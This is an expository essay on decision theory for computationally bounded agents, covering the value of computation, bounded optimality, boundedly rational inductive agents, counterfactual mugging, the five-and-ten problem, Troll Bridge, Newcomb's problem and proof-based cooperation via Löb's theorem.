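If each day of running the program costs 0.1, the agent runs it for up to 25 days, when its credence has fallen just below 0.1. It expects to win about 5.6 and spend about 1.6, so the plan is worth about 4, twice as much as betting at once. Betting at once is better if a day costs more than about 0.26. Running the program for a while and then betting whatever the result never helps, because the agent pays for the run but wins and loses in the same cases as if it had bet at once.

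Under this rule, the agent has about a 4% chance (0.6 × 0.9^25) of giving up on a program that would have halted. It could lower this chance by running the program longer, but no rule can avoid both mistakes and endless searches for every program, because the halting problem is undecidable. An agent with a credence of 1 that the program halts does worse. It never lowers that credence, so each new day still looks worth 1 for a cost of 0.1, and if the program never halts, the agent keeps running it forever.

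The assumption of a constant 10% chance also matters. If an agent tries the least promising candidates first, its chance of success rises later, so it has to compare whole plans, because looking only at the next day may lead it to stop too soon.

### Type II rationality and the value of computation

In 1971, I. J. Good called this kind of reasoning type II rationality. Type I rationality maximises expected utility, and type II also takes into account the time and effort that deliberation requires. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, illustrate the difference with chess. A program that searches every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10^50 times too long. A type II player carries out the calculations that lead to the best move it can find in the time allowed.

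Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the idea to individual computations. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's choice minus the loss from delay. The agent performs the most valuable computation available, and acts when none has a positive value. For the hour with the better solver, the value is 1 minus the loss from an hour's delay.

Valuing one step at a time takes little computation, but it can lead to serious mistakes. After one day without halting, the agent in the previous example would have a credence of about 0.57 and would still take the bet. The first day therefore can't change its choice and seems worthless. An agent that considered only single days would never start the search, even though searching is worth twice as much as betting immediately.

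### Choosing a program instead of an answer

*Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) includes the cost of computation in the payoffs. In its opening example, a player sees a random odd number with n bits and says whether it is prime. A correct answer wins $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and giving up earns $1. Under standard game theory, the player should work out the answer however large n is. But when n is large enough, most people would give up and take the dollar, because the computing power needed to win a second dollar costs more than a dollar.

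Guessing is better than taking the safe dollar only if the player is more than about 99.9% sure. Roughly one in 35 odd 100-bit numbers is prime, so a player who always said "composite" would usually be right but would lose about $27 per game on average.

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) describes a middle course, in which an agent runs a quick test and passes if the test doesn't soon settle the matter. In the $2 game, the player could divide the number by 3, 5 and 7. About 54% of odd numbers are divisible by at least one of these, so a player who says "composite" in those cases and otherwise takes the dollar earns about $1.54 on average, before costs.

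In the formal model, the agent chooses a program M instead of an answer. Its payoff u depends on the state of the world s, on M's output and on M's complexity, which can stand for running time, memory or the difficulty of thinking of the program. The agent picks the M with the highest expected payoff:

sum over states s of P(s) × u(s, output of M in s, complexity of M in s)

The states include impossible ones, in which a composite number is prime or a program halts sooner than it really does. The agent can therefore be uncertain about a mathematical fact, as in Hacking's account, and about how long a calculation will take.

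The order of events matters too. If the agent chooses a program after seeing the number, the best program just prints the right answer, but the agent doesn't know which program that is. The model must either have the agent choose before seeing the number or include impossible states to represent the agent's ignorance.

The model also gives a monetary value to help with a calculation. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, imagine a safe containing a secret number worth $1,000,000 to the agent. The combination has 40 binary digits, and somebody offers to sell the agent the first 20. Under the usual definition of the value of information, these digits are worth nothing, because they don't change the agent's probabilities for the secret number. But suppose the agent has time to try only 2^20 combinations, about a million. Without the digits, its chance of opening the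 safe is about one in a million, which is worth roughly 95 cents. With them, it is sure to open the safe, so the digits are worth nearly $1,000,000.

The value of a good algorithm depends on how the questions are chosen. In another version of the primality game, a correct answer earns 10 and passing earns 1. Suppose a wrong answer loses 10. If the questions use random numbers below 2^40, an agent that always says "composite" already earns about 9.3, so a perfect test adds little. If primes and composites are equally likely, Halpern and Pass value the perfect test at close to 9. That value is right only if the composites have no small factors, since trial division would otherwise identify most of them.

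Two sensible agents can also reach opposite conclusions because evidence takes effort to absorb. Suppose both start reading the same series of reports in the same order, and each stops once it is confident enough. If the early reports favour one answer and the later ones favour the other more strongly, an agent that leaned towards the first answer may stop before it reaches the later reports. The other agent reads on and ends up believing the second answer.

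### Deciding how long to think

Choosing a program, or how long to think, is itself a calculation. If the agent also counts the resources this calculation uses, it must decide how long to run it, which requires more calculation. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best sequence of calculations is often harder than the original problem.

Halpern and Pass leave out the computation needed to find the best program by assuming, in their 2008 model, that players already know which one it is. They defend this assumption for people with enough experience of a game. It is reasonable for someone who has played the primality game a thousand times, but much less so for someone facing an unfamiliar conjecture. In their 2011 paper, they acknowledge that even assigning a probability to "this program will halt within 10,000 steps" takes computation.

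An agent can also end the regress by fixing a simple rule in advance and not examining it further. Chess programs limit how many moves they look ahead, and Herbert Simon described agents that search until they find an option above a preset level of quality. Such rules are not guaranteed to be good ones.

Russell and Subramanian propose bounded optimality, which compares whole programs running on the agent's actual machine. If V(l, M, E) is the average result of running program l on machine M across a range of environments E, the bounded-optimal program is the l with the highest V among all the programs that M can run. Time that l spends deciding how long to think delays its action and lowers V, so the definition already accounts for every level of deliberation. If M can hold only finitely many programs, at least one of them is bounded-optimal.

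Such programs have been found for simple cases. Suppose an agent has two procedures, one that gives an answer of quality 0.5 in 5 seconds and one that gives an answer of quality 0.7 in 7 seconds. If the deadline is known to be 8 seconds, the agent should run the slower one. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slower procedure has a 30% chance of finishing and an expected value of 0.21, while the faster one has a 50% chance and an expected value of 0.25, so the agent should run the faster one. In a simulated mail sorter, which has to read each address before the next letter arrives, a well-chosen sequence of procedures beat the best single procedure by about 7% at the sorter's best operating speed.

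An agent with an unknown deadline can run the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, and so on. If its machine is four times faster, its answer at the deadline will be at least as good as that of a program designed for that deadline and run at the original speed. This is because, at the original speed, the last program it needs takes less than twice the deadline, and the earlier ones together take less time than the last. But the agent can't tell when to stop unless something announces the deadline or it knows how much value it loses by waiting. In the halting bet, repeatedly doubling the time limit would produce a search that never ends.

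Bounded optimality moves the hard work from the agent to the designer, who must find the best program the machine can run. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, and Russell and Subramanian had not identified the best one for chess. The standard also can't settle a single choice about a remote digit of pi, because the best program for that choice takes the better option without calculating anything, and the designer can't tell which program that is. To use the standard, the designer needs a range of problems and a way to measure how programs perform on them.

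### Learning which advice to follow

Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that learns from its results, rather than trying to find the best program in advance. In each round, the agent sees some options, chooses one, and states an estimate of the reward it will get. It then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

The agent gets advice from hypotheses. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and attaches a number to it, called a promise, which is the reward the agent should expect from following the recommendation. The agent considers every hypothesis in some large class, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit. It counts as a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

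- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have evidence against it. The agent must have followed the recommendation in a set of test rounds, and the total of rewards minus promises over those tests must fall without limit as the agent goes on rejecting the hypothesis.

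An agent could satisfy the first condition by estimating 0 every time. But a hypothesis that promised 0.5 and reliably delivered it would then outbid the agent in every round, and no set of tests would count against the hypothesis. An agent that meets both conditions must earn about as much as the most rewarding reliable hypothesis promises.

An agent that cannot verify first can choose by holding an auction among hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and predicts its reward. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero and receives a small allowance every round. Its bid is its predicted reward or its balance, whichever is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. It then subtracts the bid from the winner's account and adds the actual reward. A hypothesis that predicts too high a reward drains its account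 and can bid only small amounts until its allowance builds up again.

Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited allowance over time, so that the agent never stops testing one that keeps promising more, but the total given out per round must shrink towards zero. For example, hypothesis number i can receive 1/(n × i²) in each round n greater than i. Accounts never go below zero, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the allowances given so far. After a million rounds, these add up to less than 24, or less than 0.000024 per round on average.

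Coverage can take far longer to have any effect. Under this formula, the allowance for hypothesis number 100 takes more than 10^2,000 rounds to add up to 0.5. If other hypotheses keep bidding just below 0.5, the agent won't test number 100 any sooner. Replacing 1/n with 1/√n reduces the wait to about six million rounds but loosens the limit on overestimation.

The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise some hypothesis in the class could run the agent's program, recommend an option that the agent doesn't choose, and predict a reward of 1 for that option. The agent would repeatedly reject this hypothesis without ever testing it.

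### A series of pi digits

Oesterheld and colleagues apply this to the pi-digit choice by turning it into a series of choices. In round t, one option pays the 2^t-th binary digit of pi and the other pays a known amount x, which can vary from round to round.

One hypothesis recommends x and promises exactly x. The reward always matches the promise, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimate is at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, those in test rounds average 0.5, so this hypothesis also has a good record. So do hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent's estimate must therefore approach or exceed the higher of 0.5 and x, and because the agent can't overestimate, its average reward must be at least as high. Without predicting digits, the agent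 can achieve this only by taking x when x is above 0.5 and the digit when x is below 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

The argument assumes that the agent sees its reward after each round. By round 333, the position of the digit is beyond 10^100, and no physical machine could work out the reward. In a real series, the positions would have to grow slowly enough for each digit to be computed before the next round. Traders in a logical inductor don't have this constraint, because the market continues while they wait for a bet to settle.

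### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

Some choices are hard because their payoffs depend on the agent's own program. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent chooses between a guaranteed 0.5 and a box. The box contains 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, takes the 0.5, and is empty otherwise.

Suppose an agent must choose between 0.5 and a box that contains 1 if the agent takes the 0.5 and nothing if it takes the box. A logically omniscient agent can't always take the better option in this problem. If it takes the 0.5, it knows that it does, so it knows that the box contains 1 and should take the box. If it takes the box, it knows that the box is empty and should take the 0.5. More computing power doesn't help, because the contradiction comes from the agent having to know its own choice before making it.

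A BRIA that faces the offer repeatedly learns to take the guaranteed 0.5. One hypothesis recommends that option and promises 0.5, and its promise is always accurate, so the agent must earn an average of at least 0.5. The box is empty whenever the agent opens it, so the agent can open it only in a share of rounds that approaches zero. A hypothesis that recommends the box and promises 1 loses its whole bid each time the agent tests it.

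The agent never has to consider what reward the box would have given if the agent had chosen differently. Most theories of repeated choice use this comparison to measure regret, the gap between the agent's reward and what some other policy would have earned, and require the average gap to shrink to zero. An agent that always takes the guaranteed 0.5 passes up a full box in every round, so its average regret never shrinks.

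An agent can keep its regret low by choosing at random in a way that the environment can't predict. But Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require randomness, and they give an example in which low regret is a bad goal. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the first of two options. The first option gives a reward of 0.25 + p/2, and the second gives p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option gets 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes the second has no regret but gets only 0.25.

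Randomising may also take effort. Halpern and Pass show that rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium if players lose more utility by using a program that randomises than by using one that doesn't. A player who randomises could do better by always playing the move that is the best reply to the opponent, and two players with fixed moves can't both be playing their best reply.

### Guarantees for payoffs and games

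The results for pi digits and the adversarial offer are special cases of more general theorems. If a fast program can identify an option in every round and show that its reward is at least some amount, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those amounts. The agent therefore can't keep losing money to a Dutch book when it could have declined the bets.

Another theorem shows that if each round offers a lottery whose average payoff a fast program can calculate, the agent earns at least that average in the long run. The same holds for payoffs that are determined but pseudorandom relative to a set computing limit, which is the theory's justification for treating a logical coin like a real one.

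Oesterheld and colleagues also let two such agents play a game against each other. Their folk theorem states that if a pattern of play gives both players more than they can guarantee with a fixed move, some pair of BRIAs settles arbitrarily close to it. Conversely, no BRIA earns less in the long run than it can guarantee with a fixed move. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players might get 2/3 if they cooperate and 1/3 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each player can guarantee itself only 1/3, by defecting, so two BRIAs can learn to cooperate almost all the time.

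In the proof, cooperation survives a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises a reward of 1 because of when the agents test it. The two agents set aside occasional rounds for tests, in which the opponent makes the move that is worst for the tester. Defection therefore earns only 1/3 in every test, and the hypothesis builds up a very poor record, although it would have earned 1 in an ordinary round. So the coverage condition doesn't require representative tests, and an agent can reject good advice after trying it only at bad moments. The theorem is also of little use for predicting what agents will do, because it allows outcomes barely better than mutual defection as well as cooperation.

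### One choice, or a long series

A BRIA considers only the reward in the current round. If a check today would help only with tomorrow's bet, the agent learns not to run it, however valuable the answer would be, because checking lowers today's reward. To avoid this, a designer has to combine the check and the bet beforehand into a single option, such as "run the program for up to 25 days, then decide", with a deduction for running time included in its reward. If similar programs keep coming up, hypotheses that recommend different stopping times then compete on their results, and the agent can learn how long to run the programs without calculating it.

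The requirement to test every hypothesis that keeps predicting higher rewards also assumes that the agent can recover from a bad test. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each round allows a fresh choice, so a bad test reduces the agent's total reward by at most 1, and its effect on the average reward fades over time. The requirement would be dangerous if one wrong answer could ruin the agent permanently.

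The BRIA criterion guarantees performance only in the long run. An agent could choose the pi-digit option over a certain 0.6 in each of the first million rounds and still be a BRIA. The criterion allows either option in a single choice, so an agent that wants a reason to take the 0.6 needs a credence from another source. BRIAs don't supply one, because they estimate only the reward of the option they choose. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of the criterion could also produce coherent credences. They don't simply combine a logical inductor's prices with the usual rule of maximising expected utility, because the agent would need prices for what would happen if it took options it doesn't take.

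## Decision problems that turn on an unproved statement

To compare two options, an agent has to work out what would happen under each, including the one it rejects. If the agent is a program, its choice is a mathematical fact, and so is any correct prediction of that choice. Agents that reason about such facts can make several kinds of mistakes that leave them with less money. Decision theorists have constructed problems, most of them quite artificial, to isolate these mistakes.

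### Counterfactual mugging with a logical coin

A logical coin is a fact used in place of a coin flip that is determined but not yet computed, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even or odd. Suppose a very reliable predictor names such a digit and explains these terms to an agent. If the digit is even, the predictor will ask the agent for $100. If the digit is odd, the predictor will give the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been even.

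An agent that gives each parity a credence of 0.5 values a commitment to pay at:

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950

The agent should therefore be willing to commit to paying. But suppose it makes no commitment, computes the digit and finds that the digit is even. It can no longer win the $10,000, and it would gain nothing by paying $100. An agent that always acts on its latest credences therefore refuses to pay. The predictor foresees this refusal, so such an agent would have received nothing even if the digit had been odd.

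Vladimir Nesov described the version with an ordinary coin in 2009 and called it counterfactual mugging. Demski and Garrabrant give an equivalent card game that needs no extraordinary predictor. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal chance and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, she is tempted to show it, because she would then lose nothing. But Bob understands how she thinks. If she shows every low card, he will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose a dollar on every high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents each time. Before she looks, she would like to commit to never showing her card, even though keeping that commitment costs her 25 cents when the card is low.

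Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells an agent to do whatever its earlier self would have wanted to commit to. Under this theory, Alice hides her low card, and the agent pays the $100. An ordinary coin might have landed the other way, but with a logical coin the agent pays for the sake of a case that it now knows to be contradictory.

The main argument for paying is that an agent that would refuse has a reason to rewrite itself before it learns the digit, while the digit is still like a coin toss to it. A decision rule seems defective if agents would pay in advance to get rid of it.

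The main difficulty is to say how far back the agent should go. If its credence in "odd" was q at the stage from which it chooses, paying is worth:

10,000q − 100(1 − q)

This is positive when q is above 1/101, or about 1%. An agent whose credence in "odd" had fallen to 0.02 after it found strong evidence for "even" would still have wanted to commit, for an expected gain of $102. At a credence of 0.005, it would expect to lose about $50. So agents that choose at slightly different stages can reach opposite answers.

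Choosing from an even earlier stage has odd results. An agent that chose from a stage before it had worked out that 2 + 2 = 4 might pay $100 to somebody who would have rewarded it had 2 + 2 been 5. An agent that starts with a table of the first billion digits of pi was never ignorant of them, so it refuses offers that an otherwise identical agent accepts. Early credences can also be very poor. The logical induction criterion does not restrict an inductor's prices on day 1, so an agent that always chose by those prices would be following arbitrary numbers. An agent that avoids losing the $4,950 by choosing from an early stage therefore relies on beliefs it had hardly begun to form.

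An agent that chooses from an early stage can still use calculations. In the choice between a bet on a digit of pi and a certain 0.6, the ignorant agent would commit to computing the digit, if that took little enough effort, and taking the better option. Choosing from the early stage and choosing from the later one lead to different actions only when a payoff depends on what the agent would have done if a calculation had come out differently.

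The predictor's task also needs careful wording. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do after finding that the digit is even, even though a correct calculation cannot give that result. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent and tells it that the digit is even. A copy that can compute the digit finds that it is odd, realises that it is in a simulation, and agrees to pay. The real agent refuses to pay when the digit is even. It therefore gets $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses nothing if it is even, for an average of $5,000. To prevent this, the predictor has to falsify the copy's calculation as well, and it isn't clear how much other arithmetic must change to match.

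Demski and Garrabrant list updateless choice over logical facts as an open problem. Updateless decision theory assumes that an agent's earlier self can foresee every situation, but a bounded agent keeps thinking of new ones. Yet a statement about the digit is as simple as an unproved statement can be. Only the computation needed to find the digit separates the agent that would commit from the agent that would refuse.

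### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that cares only about money and can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It should take the ten, but it knows its own source code and can prove things about what it will do, and as a result it takes the five.

The problem consists of two programs that can refer to each other's code. The universe U pays $5 if the agent A takes the five and $10 if A takes the ten. A spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of this form:

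If A takes the five, U pays x, and if A takes the ten, U pays y.

A takes the five if it finds a proof that the five pays $x and the ten pays $y, with x greater than y. Otherwise it takes the ten. If A searches for long enough, it finds a proof that the five pays $5 and the ten pays $0, so it takes the five even though the five pays less.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. For any sentence P, if PA proves "if P has a proof in PA, then P is true", then PA proves P. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates how surprising this is with the Riemann hypothesis. If PA could prove even the modest claim that the hypothesis is true if it has a proof, PA could prove the hypothesis itself, whether or not the hypothesis is true. As Levine notes, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is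 a contradiction. "If a contradiction has a proof, then it is true" amounts to saying that PA is consistent. So if PA could prove its own consistency, it could prove a contradiction.

To prove Löb's theorem, we use a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L has a proof, then P". PA can carry out each of these steps:

1. Suppose L has a proof. PA can then also prove that L has a proof, since checking one is mechanical. L and "L has a proof" together give P, so P has a proof.
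2. By assumption, if P has a proof, then P is true. So if L has a proof, P is true.
3. The conclusion of step 2 is L itself, so L now has a proof.
4. By step 2 again, P is true.

In the five-and-ten problem, let P be "if A takes the five, U pays $5, and if A takes the ten, U pays $0". Suppose P has a proof. A will find it and take the five, and U will pay $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because A doesn't take the ten, and in logic a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. So if P has a proof, P is true. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P, and A finds the proof and takes the five.

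The agent takes the $5 because it can prove that taking the $10 pays nothing, and it can prove this only because it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help, since the agent has made no mistake in logic. The payoffs are trivial to compute, and Peano arithmetic can prove or disprove every sentence involved, so the whole problem comes from self-reference.

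### Repairs for spurious proofs

The agent could look for the shortest proofs first and act on the payoffs they establish. In the simple version, it would soon prove that taking the five pays $5 and taking the ten pays $10. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they depend more on the agent's code than on the universe's code, U. If someone rewrites U in a complicated way that always pays the same amounts, the genuine proofs get longer while the spurious ones hardly change.

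Others suggest that real agents are never quite certain about themselves, since their hardware can fail. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can have the same trouble within that 95%. A small doubt can also lead to absurd expectations. Suppose a robot almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may then expect turning right to end in disaster, because a damaged robot would do many other harmful things. If this is its only reason for turning left, it never learns what the right-hand path is like.

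An agent can learn by occasionally choosing at random, as long as it can't predict when it will do so. But random actions may have different consequences from habitual ones. For example, suppose an employer can read a security guard's source code. The employer might overlook a single random theft, but would not hire a guard whose policy is to steal. A guard who learned from the random theft would wrongly conclude that a policy of stealing is profitable.

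An agent that reasons with proofs can do better by taking the action for which it can prove the highest payoff. Spurious proofs that the ten pays $0 are then harmless, because the agent can also prove that the ten pays $10. A spurious proof that the five pays $10 could do harm only by making the agent take the five. The agent would then get $5, so its choice would make the proved statement false, and PA would have proved a falsehood.

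For agents that use probabilities, a common repair is the chicken rule, which tells an agent to take an action immediately if it proves that it won't. Suppose an agent with this rule had a spurious proof that taking the ten pays $0. It can also prove that taking the ten pays $10, so it could prove that it doesn't take the ten. The rule would then make it take the ten. PA could verify this by following the program, and would then prove a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, the spurious proof can't exist. The agent only has to search a little further for proofs about its own actions than for proofs about payoffs.

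The BRIAs of Oesterheld and colleagues don't need such hypotheticals, because they learn from the rewards of the options they take. Over a long series of five-and-ten problems, they come to take the ten almost every time.

Another proposal is to measure how plausible a hypothetical is by the length of its proofs. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* challenges this proposal with an example in which an agent can take a certain 5 or try an action that yields 10 if the agent's theory is consistent and 0 if it is inconsistent. Much of the later discussion concerns a version of this problem that includes a troll.

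### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, a post by Abram Demski about results of Sam Eisenstat's, describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it and PA is inconsistent. The payoffs are:

- +10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent
- −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent
- 0 if the agent wades through the stream instead

Almost everyone who has considered the question thinks that PA is consistent, so almost everyone would cross. Demski's agent uses the rule that worked for the five-and-ten problem, which is to take the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It can't prove that crossing pays +10, because this would require PA to prove its own consistency, but it does prove that crossing pays −10.

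Let T be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose T has a proof, and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent can easily prove that the stream pays 0, so it crosses only if it has also proved that crossing pays 0 or +10.
3. Crossing can't have two different payoffs, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross. But the agent does cross, and PA can prove this by following its program. PA is therefore inconsistent.
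4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So if T has a proof, T is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves T. The agent wades through the stream.

Staying off the bridge is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proof. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have collapsed. The agent seems to think that it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing.

The mistake leads to a large loss for an agent that weighs probabilities. With a credence of 0.99 that PA is consistent, crossing should be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.8. Demski considers an agent that gives credence 1 to whatever its theory proves. It follows the chicken rule, crossing if its credence that it will cross is 0, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent can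 prove that crossing has a payoff of −10, but crosses anyway. The stream had the higher expected payoff, so the agent can only have crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if the agent can prove that crossing has a payoff of −10, the statement is true, and by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it. The agent never crosses, even if we change the payoff when the bridge blows up from −10 to −0.000001, because it is certain that the bridge would blow up and so never weighs that outcome against the 10.

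Experience doesn't reliably help. In a version where the troll also punishes random crossings, Demski reports that an agent that uses a logical inductor's prices and sometimes explores at random may cross successfully for a long time, then stop for good once it notices the proof. An agent that learns from rewards and does no logical reasoning can go on crossing forever if it starts out expecting crossing to be good.

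### Is the agent's reasoning mistaken?

One commenter on the post restates the argument so that it sounds sane. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I must have proved that I am consistent. Only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up.

Demski answers that a chess player considering an unusual move should work out what it would lead to on the board. If the player instead thinks "I'd have to be mad to play that, and a madman would lose from here", good moves can look bad just because the player doesn't make them. The commenter objects that a chess player can't prove a move insane before looking at its consequences, and that the bridge is a rare exception.

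Demski also compares the agent to a smoker in a standard puzzle, where a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, but smoking itself is harmless. Someone who avoids cigarettes only because smoking would be evidence of the lesion gives up a pleasure and is no healthier. The agent at the bridge likewise treats its own action as evidence of a defect that the action doesn't cause.

Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem weakens another reply, that the original theorem doesn't apply to real agents because they can find only finitely many proofs. The argument needs only that a proof within the agent's search limit would make T true, and the bounded version covers that case when the limit is large enough.

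We could also tell the agent to distrust any proof that passes through the inconsistency of PA, but mathematicians constantly assume something false and derive a contradiction from it. A logic that forbade this would lose much normal reasoning, and nobody in the discussion offers one that keeps the reasoning an agent needs.

The argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does when it finds no proof or when two options tie. Demski doesn't think this saves the agent, since we can adjust the troll to match, and a sensible agent shouldn't depend on such details. In his view, agents need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but the rule prevents them from crossing the bridge. He accepts that the problem may be too hard, and he uses it mainly to test theories of hypothetical reasoning.

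Troll Bridge depends on both independence and self-reference. If PA could prove its own consistency, the agent would prove that crossing yields +10. If the troll's condition were an ordinary independent sentence unrelated to the agent's proofs, step 4 would fail and the agent could weigh the risk.

### Agent simulates predictor

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and a closed box, and may take either the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise.

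Suppose an agent knows that the predictor is reliable and judges each choice by what it would reveal about the prediction. It expects about $1,000,000 from taking only the closed box and about $1,000 from taking both, so it takes one. With a much faster computer, the same agent could run the predictor's program and see the prediction before choosing. Taking both boxes would then yield $1,000 more than taking one, whether the closed box is full ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000) or empty ($1,000 instead of nothing), so the agent would take both. The predictor can foresee this without much computing power, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent with the faster computer gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

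The extra computing power hurts only some agents. Causal decision theory, which judges actions by what they cause, tells an agent to take both boxes from the start, because the choice can't change what is in them. An agent that follows this theory gets $1,000 however powerful its computer is.

We can see what the faster agent should have done by listing its possible patterns of response:

| If it computes "one box" | If it computes "both boxes" | Predictions that come true | What the agent gets |
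|---|---|---|---|
| takes one | takes one | "one box" | $1,000,000 |
| takes both | takes both | "both boxes" | $1,000 |
| takes one | takes both | either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| takes both | takes one | neither | no accurate prediction exists |

An agent that does whatever the predictor predicted leaves the outcome to the predictor, a point Demski and Garrabrant make about predictors in general. A predictor can control an agent by choosing among the predictions that would come true, but the agent's pattern of responses determines which ones those are. The best pattern is to take one box whatever the simulation shows.

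A reliable predictor never fills the box for an agent that would take both boxes on finding it full. Defenders of taking both boxes object that an agent that has computed that the box is full gives up $1,000 by leaving the other one. Updateless decision theory recommends taking one box, for the same reason that it recommends paying in counterfactual mugging. An important difference between the cases is that the prediction depends on the agent's program, whereas the agent's policy has no effect on a digit of pi. An agent can therefore think it foolish to pay because of a digit that pi could not have had, and still take one box.

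The agent must also reach its decision in a way that the weaker predictor can follow. If it concludes that one box is best only after a calculation that the predictor can't reproduce, the predictor may fail to foresee the choice and leave the box empty. A simple rule near the start of the program to take one box without running the simulation is easier to verify than a sophisticated argument at the end. Only an agent powerful enough to run the simulation can fall into this trap, and the information it gains is harmful because it concerns the agent's own choice.

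### Programs that look for proof of cooperation

If both players can read each other's code, neither has to be the better predictor. Critch uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A player always gets one more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the opponent does. But a player that submits a program can make its move depend on the opponent's program.

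The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. This works but is fragile, because an extra comment in one program's code is enough to make both defect.

Programs could instead run each other and copy the move they observe. If A runs B and B runs A, neither ever finishes. One solution is to give each program a small chance, such as 5%, of cooperating without running the other. A chain of simulations then ends after about 20 levels on average. The last program cooperates, and every program above it copies that move. However, the program also cooperates with a pure defector 5% of the time, which lowers its average payoff in that case from 1 to 0.95. According to Levine, supporters of simulation consider it more robust than proof.

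FairBot is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano et al., 2014) uses it to obtain cooperation between programs that needn't be identical. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. To see why, let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If P has a proof, each FairBot finds it and cooperates, so P is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication from the code of the two programs, so by Löb's theorem P has a proof, and both FairBots cooperate. Similar circular reasoning cost the agent $5 in the five-and-ten problem, but here it leads to cooperation.

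Neither player can gain by replacing its FairBot, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also derives. If PA proves only true statements, it can't prove that a defector will cooperate, so FairBot defects against any program that defects against it. Switching to such a program lowers the player's payoff from 2 to 1.

### A search that ends

This FairBot may search forever, so nobody can use it. Critch studied a version, FairBot_k, that looks only at proofs of up to k symbols and defects if it finds none. He asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies would do for a very large k. At first, all of them got the answer or the reasoning wrong. Most expected both searches to find no proof and both programs to defect, and others predicted cooperation for bad reasons, such as that it would be better for both.

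Critch's bounded theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, such as "two copies of FairBot_k cooperate". Suppose PA proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k) is true. Then, for every k above some threshold, p(k) is true and PA can prove it. Two copies of FairBot_k therefore cooperate once k is large enough. Critch also states the theorem for other limits on proof length, as long as they grow sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k.

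The proof follows the same steps as Löb's but must also account for proof lengths. It needs a single general argument that covers every k and whose length doesn't depend on k. FairBot_k therefore doesn't need a proof that it proves that it proves, and so on for k levels. Applying the general argument to a particular k mainly requires writing that number down, which takes about log₂ k binary digits. For k = 10^100, this is only 333 digits, so the argument fits easily within the limit.

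Critch also proves that different programs can cooperate in this way, even with different search limits. Each program must cooperate if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and must extend its search limit for opponents with long code.

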